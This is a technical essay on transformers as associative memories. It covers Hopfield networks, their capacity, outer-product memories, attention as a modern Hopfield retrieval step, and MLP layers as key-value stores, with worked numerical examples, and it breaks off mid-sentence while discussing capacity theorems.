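# Transformers as associative memories and their connection to modern Hopfield networks

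## Associative memory and the two stores in a transformer

An associative memory returns stored content when it receives a cue similar to that content or paired with it. The term comes from psychology, where it describes how half a name brings back the whole. In the 1970s and 1980s, mathematicians and physicists turned the idea into networks of simple units whose behaviour they could calculate, the best known of which is the Hopfield network. Interest revived when *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) showed that one retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, a descendant of the original, has the same formula as attention, the central operation of the transformer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. The transformer's other main component, the MLP layer,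 can also be written as a table of keys and values. The theory of associative memory therefore offers an account of how language models store and retrieve information. Judging that account requires knowing which memory a result describes and what the result counts.

### Lookup by content

Ordinary computer memory retrieves items by address. A program requests cell 40,312 and receives whatever is stored there, so one wrong digit returns something unrelated. Lookup by content uses part of an item to retrieve the whole. The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a journal reference. If the memory holds the full citation of a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve all of it, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even with the name misspelled as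 "Vannier".

That memory is autoassociative, meaning it returns a stored pattern when given a damaged copy of it. A heteroassociative memory returns a different item paired with the cue, as "Paris" might bring back "Eiffel Tower". The query is the vector used to look up a memory, the key is the vector the query is matched against, and the value is the vector returned. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to the entries in a book's index, which help a reader find a page but don't contain what it says. Separating keys from values lets a system make its keys easy to tell apart without distorting the stored content.

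### The Hopfield network of 1982

A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each in one of two states. Hopfield wrote the states as 0 and 1; most later work uses $-1$ and $+1$, which shortens the formulas. To store $p$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^p$, each a list of $N$ signs, one sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\xi_i^1\xi_j^1+\xi_i^2\xi_j^2+\dots+\xi_i^p\xi_j^p}{N}\quad\text{for }i\neq j,\quad\text{and}\quad w_{ii}=0.$$

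This is the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb: two units that agree in many patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. Retrieval starts from the damaged pattern and updates one unit at a time, in random order:

$$x_i\leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i),\qquad h_i=\sum_{j}w_{ij}x_j.$$

The process always comes to rest, and the proof uses an energy function, a number assigned to each state of the network:

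$$E(x)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

Changing unit $i$ by $\Delta x_i$ changes the energy by $-\Delta x_i\,h_i$. The update only ever moves $x_i$ towards the sign of $h_i$, so the product $\Delta x_i h_i$ is never negative and the energy never rises. There are finitely many states, so the network must end in a local minimum. (The argument needs symmetric weights, which the Hebbian rule supplies.)

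The minima lie near the stored patterns because few units flip when the network starts exactly in one of those patterns. In that state, the input $h_i$ is a term with the correct sign and size close to 1, plus a sum of contributions from the other patterns. For random patterns, that sum behaves like Gaussian noise with variance about $p/N$. A unit flips wrongly only when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. With $p=0.14N$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, so about 0.4% of units flip.

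Hopfield checked this by simulating networks of 30 and 100 units. With 5 patterns stored in 100 units, the patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half of them drifted to a state with fewer than 5 wrong units, and the rest ended in quite different states. He put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns for $N$ units. When he started a 30-unit network with 5 stored patterns from random states, roughly 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern, 5% very close to one, and 10% in stable states "of no obvious meaning". *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) illustrates that such spurious minima are often blends of stored patterns. Modern Hopfield networks use a steeper energy function, which weakens the interference between patterns and greatly raises the capacity.

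Three years later, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate the limit for large networks. Retrieval works up to 0.138 patterns per unit. At that load, the network settles into states that differ from the stored patterns in 1.5% of the units. This is more than the 0.4% above because the first wrong flips disturb other units. Just beyond that load, the states that resemble stored patterns vanish abruptly. The result also resolved an apparent contradiction with other researchers' proofs that patterns are stable only below $N/(2\ln N)$, which is the limit for recall with no errors. For 1,000 units, the limit is 138 patterns if some errors are allowed and about 72 if none are.

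Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, reviews forty years of refinements, which have moved the figure of 0.138 only to 0.1382. But the figure depends on the learning rule and the kind of data. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) compares the Hebbian rule's 0.14 patterns per unit with a theoretical upper bound of 2 for other learning rules. Nearly all of the calculations also assume that patterns are independent, which is seldom true of real data. Stojnic replaces each pattern with a group of noisy copies and tests whether the network can recover the original, which it never stored. The capacity then depends on the number of copies and how closely they resemble the original.

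### An outer-product memory by hand

The heteroassociative counterpart is older. In 1972 the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen described a memory that stores pairs by summing, over all of them, the value vector times the transposed key vector:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Retrieval multiplies $W$ by the query. If each value equals its key, $W$ is again the Hebbian matrix, up to scaling and the zeroed diagonal.

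Take two pairs in two dimensions, with keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$ and values $v_1=(0,1)$ and $v_2=(1,0)$. The sum of the two outer products is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Looking up $k_1$ gives $Wk_1=(0,1)$, which is exactly $v_1$. The keys are orthogonal, so the second pair contributes nothing.

Now tilt the second key to $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. It still has length 1, but its dot product with $k_1$ is 0.6. The matrix becomes

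$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk_1=(0.6,\,1)=v_1+0.6\,v_2.$$

The extra $0.6\,v_2$ is crosstalk, the error in retrieval caused by other stored items that overlap with the cue. In general, for keys of length 1,

$$Wk_i=v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j.$$

The output is no longer $v_1$, but the retrieval still succeeds if the system only has to pick the right answer from a list by taking the dot product of the output with each candidate. Then $v_1$ scores 1 and $v_2$ scores 0.6, so the system still picks $v_1$, with a margin of 0.4. Adding a third pair, with key $(0.8,0.6)$ and value $(0.8,-0.6)$, changes the output for $k_1$ to $(1.24,0.52)$. The correct value now scores 0.52, below both the second value at 1.24 and the third at 0.68.

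In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that with many random keys, the ratio of crosstalk noise power to signal power is about $n/d$, where $n$ is the number of stored pairs and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. Faithful recall of the value vector therefore needs $n$ to stay around $d$ or below. If the memory only has to pick the right answer from a list, a $d\times d$ matrix can hold close to the order of $d^2$ pairs.

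Hopfield saw a different fault in these linear memories. Given a cue that is 60% one stimulus and 40% another, a linear memory returns the same mixture of the two outputs. Because his network applies a sign function, it instead returns one output, with high probability the one paired with the stronger stimulus.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. From there each position in the text carries a running vector $x_t$, and successive layers add their outputs to it. This running sum is the residual stream. A transformer block makes two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

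$$x_t\leftarrow x_t+\text{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_t),\qquad x_t\leftarrow x_t+\text{MLP}(x_t).$$

After the last block, the model compares $x_t$ with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions. Three trained matrices turn the vector at each position into a query $q_t=W_Qx_t$, a key $k_t=W_Kx_t$ and a value $v_t=W_Vx_t$. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

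$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot q_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(\beta\,k_j\cdot q_t)}.$$

The formula for the weights is the softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The factor $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which transformers normally set to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, and another trained matrix combines their outputs.

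The tilted keys from the earlier example show what $\beta$ does. The query $(1,0)$ scores 1 against the first key and 0.6 against the second. With $\beta=1$ the softmax gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40, which separates the two values slightly less well than the plain matrix did. With $\beta=10$ the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, which removes almost all of the crosstalk.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the rows of the first matrix as keys and those of the second as values:

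$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i,$$

where $f$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the 16-layer model they studied, $d$ was 1,024 and each layer had $m=4{,}096$ such pairs, 65,536 in all. MLP layers held about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer of that period. Many later models multiply $f(k_i\cdot x)$ by a second dot product, a gate, which changes the coefficients and leaves the weighted sum of values in place.

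### One formula and two lifespans

All of these are versions of one expression:

$$f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,s(k_i\cdot x).$$

| Memory | $s$ | Source of the keys and values | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-product memory | identity | whatever pairs one stores | as long as the matrix |
| Attention | softmax | the current prompt | discarded after use |
| MLP layer | activation function | training | permanent unless someone changes the weights |

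(For attention the notation is slightly loose, because each softmax weight depends on all the scores and not only on its own.)

How much storage the memory needs depends on $s$. When $s$ is the identity, one matrix of fixed size can replace the whole list of pairs. For the softmax, Zhong and colleagues show that the exponential is equivalent to a dot product between keys with infinitely many coordinates, so no finite matrix reproduces it exactly. Attention therefore keeps the list, called the KV cache, which grows by one key and one value per head with every token.

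The keys and values in that cache form the model's context memory, and the associations held in its trained parameters form its weight memory. If a prompt says that a locker code is 4417 and later asks for the code, the answer comes from context memory. The model draws on weight memory when a prompt asks for the capital of France without having named the city. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) uses older terms for the same division, fast weights for what a network retains while it processes a sequence and slow weights for general knowledge learned from the training corpus.

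The attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained parameters that can hold associations of their own, so attention can serve as weight memory as well as context memory. Zhong and colleagues come close to overlooking this by equating attention with context memory and MLP layers with weight memory. Terminology adds to the confusion, since *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, classes the KV cache with the weights as "parametric memory" because both are internal to the model. The survey does note that persistence within this class ranges from caches that last one session to durable edits of the parameters.

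Every trained matrix can also be seen as an outer-product memory. Gershman and colleagues describe a theorem by Irie and co-workers that a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its initial weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each training input. The keys are the layer's inputs, and the values are the error signals sent back during training. The theorem is exact, but it holds whatever the layer has learned. It gives no reason to expect the matrix to store "Paris" and "France" as a pair, because the sum is made up of corrections accumulated over training. It also makes "the number of memories" in an MLP layer ambiguous. Geva and colleagues count the rows, 4,096 per layer, but if memories are counted as superposed outer products, the same matrices could hold far more associations than they have rows.

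### Patterns, associations and bits

"Capacity" refers to three different quantities in this literature. In the Hopfield result, it is the number of patterns, each a complete state of the network. In work on outer-product memories, it is usually the number of associations, meaning keys for which the right answer scores higher than its competitors. In information theory, it is the number of bits.

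Two memories can hold the same amount of information but store very different numbers of items. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units stores 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or somewhat under 138,000 bits after allowing for errors. An association that picks one answer out of 1,000 equally likely ones is worth about 10 bits, so a memory with 13,800 such associations would hold about as much information as the Hopfield network. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) say their scaling laws differ from Hopfield's because their memory chooses from a fixed list of candidates, while a Hopfield network of $N$ units has to arrive at one of $2^N$ possible states.

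Hopfield measured his network's storage capacity in bits. He reduced each weight to its sign, so a symmetric matrix for 100 units could hold at most about 5,000 bits. The most he could store in it was about 1,250 bits, at roughly 13 patterns, or a quarter of a bit per weight.

Results about one memory or one unit of capacity are often applied to another without comment. The best-known case is the theorem that a modern Hopfield network can store a number of patterns exponential in their dimension. The theorem concerns how many patterns a query can distinguish in a memory that keeps every pattern in full, so that $n$ patterns of dimension $d$ take up $nd$ numbers. It is relevant to context memory, where attention keeps the full list, but it does not establish how many facts fit into the weights of a trained model, where the number of parameters is fixed before training. Conversely, a measurement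 of bits per parameter does not show how long a prompt can grow before attention confuses two of its entries.

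## The formal match between Hopfield retrieval, attention and MLP layers

With Hebbian weights, the energy of the 1982 Hopfield network equals, up to a constant,

$$E(x)=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}(\xi^\mu\cdot x)^2.$$

Each stored pattern lowers the energy by an amount that depends on the square of its overlap with the current state. In a network of 1,000 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 1,000, while an unrelated random pattern has an overlap of about ±32. Squaring makes the match count about 1,000 times as much as any one unrelated pattern, but interference from 138 patterns is enough to make retrieval fail.

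In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power. A fourth power raises the ratio from a thousand to a million. A year later Mete Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential, which grows faster than any power. The states of these modern Hopfield networks were still lists of +1s and −1s, but gradient training needs quantities that can change in small steps.

### From the energy to the softmax

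Ramsauer and colleagues adapted the exponential energy to continuous vectors. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added half the squared length of the state. In their notation the stored patterns are $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the state is $\xi$, the reverse of the letters above:

$$E(\xi)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi)+\tfrac12\,\xi\cdot\xi+\text{const}.$$

The first term is a smoothed version of the negative of the largest overlap, and the smoothing vanishes as $\beta$ grows. On its own, this term would let the energy fall without limit as the state vector grew longer in the direction of a pattern. The quadratic term prevents this. Binary networks didn't have this problem because a vector of $N$ signs has a fixed length.

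Differentiating the logarithm multiplies each pattern by its share of the sum of exponentials, and those shares are the softmax weights. With the patterns as the columns of a matrix $X$,

$$\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi).$$

A gradient-descent step of size 1 subtracts this from $\xi$, which leaves

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi).$$

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns.

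Gradient steps can overshoot and raise the energy, but this one can't. The quadratic term is convex, meaning it curves upwards, and the logarithmic term with its minus sign is concave. A concave function lies on or below each of its tangents. Replacing the logarithmic term with its tangent at the current state $\xi_t$ therefore gives an upper bound on the energy. If $m_t$ stands for $X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi_t)$, completing the square turns that bound into

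$$E(\xi)\le\tfrac12\lVert\xi-m_t\rVert^2+c_t,$$

where $c_t$ does not depend on $\xi$ and the two sides are equal at $\xi=\xi_t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\xi=m_t$, which is exactly where the update goes. Comparing the bound at the two points gives

$$E(\xi_{t+1})\le E(\xi_t)-\tfrac12\lVert\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\rVert^2.$$

So every step lowers the energy by at least half the square of the step's length. Since the energy is bounded below, the step lengths must converge to zero.

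Ramsauer and colleagues derive the result from a general method, the concave-convex procedure, and call it global convergence, meaning that the energy converges from any starting point. It may converge at a local minimum or a saddle point, which need not have the lowest energy or lie near a stored pattern.

### Three kinds of fixed point

For the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the query $(0.8,0.3)$, the overlaps are 0.8, 0.3 and $-0.8$, so the query most resembles the first pattern. With $\beta=1$ the softmax weights are 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and one update gives about $(0.44,0.34)$. With $\beta=8$ the first pattern gets 98% of the weight, and the result is about $(0.98,0.02)$.

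Repeating the update at $\beta=8$ brings the state to about $(0.9997,0.0003)$, which is one kind of fixed point, close to a single stored pattern. It doesn't match the pattern exactly because the softmax never gives the other patterns zero weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) removes this small error by replacing the softmax with other functions.

At $\beta=1$, repeated updates give $(0.44,0.34)$, $(0.25,0.39)$ and $(0.14,0.42)$, and converge near $(0,0.44)$. The energy, leaving out the constant, falls from $-1.03$ to $-1.13$, then $-1.16$, and finally about $-1.17$. The updates converge as the theorem guarantees, but not to a stored pattern. The query was closer to $(1,0)$ than to $(-1,0)$, but the end point is equally far from both. This is the global type of fixed point, which averages over all the patterns. The weights here are 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28, so it lies slightly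 off the plain mean, $(0,0.33)$.

The metastable state lies between these two and averages several similar patterns instead of returning one. If the patterns are instead $(0.98,0.2)$, $(0.98,-0.2)$ and $(-1,0)$, with $\beta=8$, a query equal to the first pattern moves to $(0.98,0.06)$, then to $(0.98,0.02)$, and ends at $(0.98,0)$, midway between the first two patterns. This state gives the third pattern almost no weight but merges the first two. Raising $\beta$ above about 25 gives each of those two its own fixed point, so whether similar patterns are retrieved separately depends on $\beta$ as well as on the patterns themselves.

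Ramsauer and colleagues measure how distinct a pattern $x_i$ is by its separation, $\Delta_i=x_i\cdot x_i-\max_{j\neq i}x_i\cdot x_j$. The separation is only 0.08 for $(0.98,0.2)$, compared with 1 for $(1,0)$ in the first example.

### Keys and queries in place of patterns and states

To turn the update into attention, let $r_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The keys $k_i=W_Kr_i$ serve as the stored patterns and the query $q_t=W_Qr_t$ as the starting state. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the softmax weights $a_{ti}$ identical to those of attention. One Hopfield update then returns $\sum_i a_{ti}k_i$, whereas attention replaces the keys in this sum with the values $v_i=W_Vr_i$ and returns $\sum_i a_{ti}v_i$.

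To account for this difference, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the retrieved vector by another matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key. In their notation the values are $YW_KW_V$, where the rows of $Y$ are the input vectors. They then replace the product $W_KW_V$ with a single freely trained matrix to get the transformer's formula.

How selective the lookup is depends on the lengths of the keys and queries as well as on $\beta$, so it can still vary when $\beta$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. For example, when $d_k=64$, $\beta$ is $1/8$. If the entries of the keys and queries have a typical size of 1, each vector has a length of about 8, and the lookup is as selective as it would be with $\beta=8$ and vectors of length 1. Training can change these lengths, and so change how selective each head is.

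### Where the match stops

Dehghani (2026) states in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that the match is exact when the keys and values are the same vectors. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* describes this case as single-head attention with identity projection matrices.

In a transformer, the values are not a function of the keys. A head in a model with 1,024-dimensional vectors might use 64-dimensional keys, so $W_K$ discards most of what is in $r_i$. Two tokens can have the same key and different values, and no function of the key could then return both. (For one short prompt, with no more than 64 tokens and linearly independent keys, some matrix does convert every key into its value. A new prompt needs a new matrix.)

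The attention output also lies in a different space from the query. Even when both have 64 coordinates, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ give those coordinates unrelated meanings, so scoring the output against the keys would not give a meaningful similarity. The Hopfield update can repeat because its output lies in the same space as its input.

A transformer performs one retrieval step per attention layer. The layer adds the heads' combined output to the old vector, while the Hopfield update replaces the old state. The next attention layer has its own matrices and receives changed vectors at every position, so it searches a different set of patterns. Each head also has its own energy function, and the sum of several heads' outputs need not lower any one of them.

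The causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions. This makes little difference to a single lookup, because the query is compared with fewer keys. It matters for any attempt to define one energy for the whole sequence. With the mask, the third token can affect the seventh but not the reverse, whereas a shared energy would make the influence mutual, as the symmetric weights of the 1982 network do.

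*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (2022) argues that the Hopfield account explains neither the learned projections nor the use of several heads, and acknowledges the same gap in its own theory. It finds a better fit in cross-attention, where a decoder looks up vectors produced by a separate encoder, so the stored patterns are separate from the state. Most large language models have only a decoder, though, so they lack cross-attention.

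### Why separate values leave no energy

Suppose the outputs did lie in the same space as the queries, so that the step could repeat. Separate values would still generally destroy the energy function. Take four keys at the points of a compass and pair each with the next one round:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ |
| $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| $(0,-1)$ | $(1,0)$ |

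With $\beta=8$, the query $(1,0)$ returns $(0,1)$ to within 0.001. Feeding each output back in as the next query gives $(-1,0)$, then $(0,-1)$, then $(1,0)$ again, and the state keeps cycling. No energy function can decrease at every step of a cycle, because its value would have to be lower when the state returns to its starting point than it was at the start.

All four lookups in this loop succeed. The memory is heteroassociative and stores a sequence, so each pattern retrieves the next and repeated retrieval never settles at a fixed point. The energy function applies to autoassociative retrieval, which restores a pattern from a damaged copy. Most of what attention does as a key-value lookup doesn't depend on that function.

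The general reason lies in the derivatives. A step can be the gradient of some function only if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric. For attention that matrix is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial q}=\beta\sum_i a_i\,(v_i-\bar v)(k_i-\bar k)^{\top},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar k$ are the averages under the softmax weights. If the values equal the keys, this is $\beta$ times a covariance matrix, which is always symmetric. Unrelated values almost never make it so. Some special pairings still have an energy, for example when one symmetric positive definite matrix converts every key into its value, but nothing in ordinary training produces such a pairing.

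Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, acknowledge that untied weights violate the assumption used to show that the energy falls, and they leave the energy of their own model open. Similarly, according to *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024), random asymmetric couplings can produce chaos or steady activity that never reaches equilibrium when a network's output returns as its input.

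### The defence of a single step

Defenders of the Hopfield reading reply that one step is usually enough. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update multiplies the distance to the right fixed point by at most

$$2\beta N(N-1)M^2\exp\!\big(-\beta(\Delta_i-2\delta M)\big),$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern and $\delta$ is the distance from pattern $i$ to the query or to the fixed point, whichever is greater. In the first example at $\beta=8$, one update cuts the distance from 0.36 to about 0.025. The bound itself comes out near 10 and so guarantees nothing, but at $\beta=100$ it falls to about one billionth. For well-separated patterns, then, a layer that runs once loses almost nothing by not running again.

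This answers the objection about iteration, but it makes the energy less important. If an attention head performs only one retrieval step, the softmax weights alone determine the result, and it doesn't matter whether further steps would have lowered the energy.

There is also evidence that further steps do harm. Sargolzaei (2026), in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, points out that a Hopfield update depends on the query only through its overlaps with the stored patterns, so any part of the query orthogonal to all of them is lost after one step. Later steps can send different queries to the same fixed point. This is useful for retrieving a stored item, but not for a layer whose output should still reflect the query's content. When Sargolzaei iterated trained attention to convergence, retrieval accuracy fell to near chance. The attention had been trained for one step, which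 could explain the drop, but training methods designed for repeated steps also failed.

Sargolzaei connects this with 2025 work by Smart and colleagues, which showed that a single attention step can be the best way to remove noise from an input, better than returning a stored pattern exactly. This supports using one step, but it also means that the fixed points, which correspond to memories in the theory, can be the wrong description of a layer's output.

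A different defence keeps the energy and gives up convergence. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes each head as one step of gradient descent on the Hopfield energy. On this reading the residual sum has a natural place. A step shorter than 1 leaves part of the old state behind, and Masumura and Taki write the result as

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\xi+(1-\alpha)\,X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi),$$

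with $\alpha=0$ giving the attention output alone. A transformer adds the two terms at full strength instead of averaging them, so this comes close to the residual sum without reproducing it.

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, obtain the exact sum by dropping the quadratic term. They define the energy on the residual-stream vector itself, with one logarithmic term for each head:

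$$\varepsilon(x\mid r_1,\dots,r_t)=-\frac1\beta\sum_{\text{heads}}\log\sum_{i\le t}\exp\!\big(\beta\,(W_Kr_i)\cdot(W_Qx)\big).$$

A gradient step of size 1 from $x=r_t$ adds $\sum_{\text{heads}}W_Q^\top\sum_i a_{ti}W_Kr_i$ to $r_t$. This is multi-head attention with its residual connection, provided that each head uses its key matrix for the values and the transpose of its query matrix to map the output back to the space of $r_t$. The update is compatible with a causal mask because each position has its own energy, computed from earlier vectors that stay fixed during the step.

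This construction answers most of the objections, but it ties together four matrices that ordinary transformers train separately. It also fits poorly with rotary position encoding, which Llama-style models use. Rotary encoding rotates keys and queries by amounts that depend on their positions, and under this construction it would make each value depend on the position of the query. Xu and colleagues used a simpler distance penalty instead. In models of 86 to 162 million parameters, tying the matrices halved the attention parameters and raised test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly.

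Dropping the quadratic term also removes the minima at which patterns could be stored. The remaining function is concave, so a gradient step always lowers it. A layer of this kind moves its input towards directions that resemble earlier tokens, but it does not settle into a memory in Hopfield's sense.

### MLP layers without the softmax

The key-value reading of MLP layers started from a design by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who in 2015 described a neural memory with a trainable list of keys and values:

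$$\text{MN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{softmax}(k\cdot x)_i\,v_i.$$

Geva and colleagues compared this with the formula for an MLP layer and found one difference, which is that the MLP layer uses an activation function $f(k_i\cdot x)$ in place of the softmax. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had made a similar observation in 2019. They moved the MLP parameters into the attention layers, so that one softmax covered both the tokens of the current prompt and a set of trained vectors that stayed the same for every prompt. The model worked, which shows that a trained set of vectors and a set built from the prompt can share one mechanism. As Geva and colleagues note, this doesn't show what MLP layers do in an unmodified transformer.

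Without the softmax, an MLP layer behaves quite differently from attention. If a layer with ReLU activation uses the three patterns from the first example as both keys and values, the query $(0.8,0.3)$ produces coefficients 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the output equals the query. Doubling the query doubles the output and leaves the proportions unchanged, whereas in attention it would sharpen the choice as much as doubling $\beta$. A ReLU layer has no equivalent of $\beta$, but a bias can make it selective. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves only the first pattern active, with a coefficient of 0.3.

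The coefficients in an MLP layer are also independent of each other. Adding another key leaves the existing coefficients unchanged, while adding a token to a prompt reduces the softmax weight on all the others. If no key matches, a ReLU layer returns zero, but attention still returns a weighted average of the value vectors because its weights must sum to 1.

Zhong and colleagues treat the differences between attention and MLP layers as design choices within one kind of memory. They focus on the kernel, which measures how similar a key is to the query. For random keys, ReLU sets negative matches to zero, which halves the noise-to-signal ratio of the plain outer-product memory. Attention's exponential suppresses noise far more. The remaining differences are more a matter of custom than of mathematics. Attention normally has several heads and normalises its weights, while MLP layers often have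 gates. Large models may also divide an MLP layer into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them, which amounts to searching part of the key list. Zhong and colleagues point out that designers can do the same in attention by grouping the keys into blocks and searching only the most promising ones.

Zhong and colleagues also propose a reason for the different kernels. Attention often has to find one particular token in the prompt, which requires precision. MLP layers have to compress a whole training corpus into a fixed number of parameters, and a less precise kernel may let unrelated facts share the same keys. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Anthropic replaced the usual activation with SoLU, a function that includes an exponential. The hidden units became easier to interpret individually, but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This fits the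 hypothesis, though changing the activation also affects training in other ways. Their account is a discussion piece rather than a formal paper.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to any two-layer network. All of them have the form $\sum_i v_i f(k_i\cdot x)$, including one with random weights or one trained to add numbers. The rows of the first matrix can therefore always be called keys, but only studying a trained model can show whether a given row responds to a recognisable input or whether its value holds a useful answer.

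### Hidden units as memories

A network that covers both kinds of layer came from neuroscience. A Hopfield energy with a cubic term implies connections that each link three neurons at once, while an ordinary synapse links two. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neuro-Biology and Machine Learning*, showed that pairwise connections suffice if the network has a second group of neurons. Feature neurons $v_i$ hold the current state, and each hidden neuron $h_\mu$ stands for one memory. The memory itself is the list of connection strengths $\xi_{\mu i}$ between that hidden neuron and the features:

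$$\tau_h\frac{dh_\mu}{dt}=\sum_i\xi_{\mu i}\,g_i-h_\mu,\qquad \tau_f\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\sum_\mu\xi_{\mu i}\,f_\mu-v_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $f_\mu$ are the outputs of the two groups, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_h$ set how quickly each group responds. The first equation scores the state against every memory, and the second rebuilds the state from the memories with high scores.

The energy has one term for each group of neurons and a third, $-\sum_{\mu,i}f_\mu\,\xi_{\mu i}\,g_i$, that joins the groups. The derivatives of this third term must supply the input to both groups. Because it contains only one set of weights, the connections from features to memories must equal those from memories to features. This is equivalent to requiring that keys equal values. Krotov and Hopfield concede that real synapses need not meet this condition, and say that a network without it would be more biological but harder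 to analyse.

Suppose the hidden neurons respond instantly, their outputs are the softmax of their inputs, and the features simply output their own values. The two equations then reduce to

$$\tau_f\frac{dv}{dt}=\Xi^\top\text{softmax}(\Xi v)-v,$$

where $\Xi$ has the memories as rows. A time step of length $\tau_f$ gives the update of Ramsauer and colleagues with $\beta=1$. This route avoids taking the logarithm of an earlier energy, which Krotov and Hopfield regard as a heuristic step. In attention, the softmax weight on a token is the activity of one hidden neuron, so every prompt creates a temporary hidden layer with one neuron per token in each head.

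Replacing the softmax with a separate activation function for each hidden neuron gives $\Xi^\top f(\Xi v)$, an MLP layer whose values equal its keys. Its energy is

$$E(v)=\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2-\sum_\mu F(\xi_\mu\cdot v),\qquad F'=f.$$

The tangent argument used for the softmax also works here as long as $f$ never decreases, which is true of ReLU. Tying the two matrices of an MLP layer therefore restores an energy that never rises. With ReLU and no bias, however, the layer still doesn't provide memories in Hopfield's sense. Doubling $v$ multiplies the energy by four, so the energy can have no isolated minimum away from zero to store a pattern.

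Gated MLP layers fit the theory less closely. Xu and colleagues derive one as a gradient step on an energy, holding the gate's output fixed during the step. The derivation again requires two of the three matrices to be tied. They write that, unlike with their energy for attention, "the link to memory association here is unclear", and they do not guarantee convergence.

Each memory in the two-layer network needs its own hidden neuron, so the network can never store more patterns than it has hidden neurons, even if a steeper energy would allow more. Krotov and Hopfield attribute the large capacity of modern Hopfield networks to the extra connections, each of which holds no more information than a connection in the 1982 network.

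## Theorems on how many patterns attention can retrieve

The number of hidden neurons limits how many patterns a modern Hopfield network can store, and so does the need to tell the patterns apart during retrieval. The capacity theorems concern the second limit. Let $d$ be the number of units or coordinates in each pattern, and $N$ the number of stored patterns.

### From squares to exponentials

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, estimated how much capacity a higher power adds by comparing signal with noise. Suppose a network with power $n$ is in one of its stored patterns and one unit flips. The overlap with that pattern falls from $d$ to $d-2$, which raises the energy by

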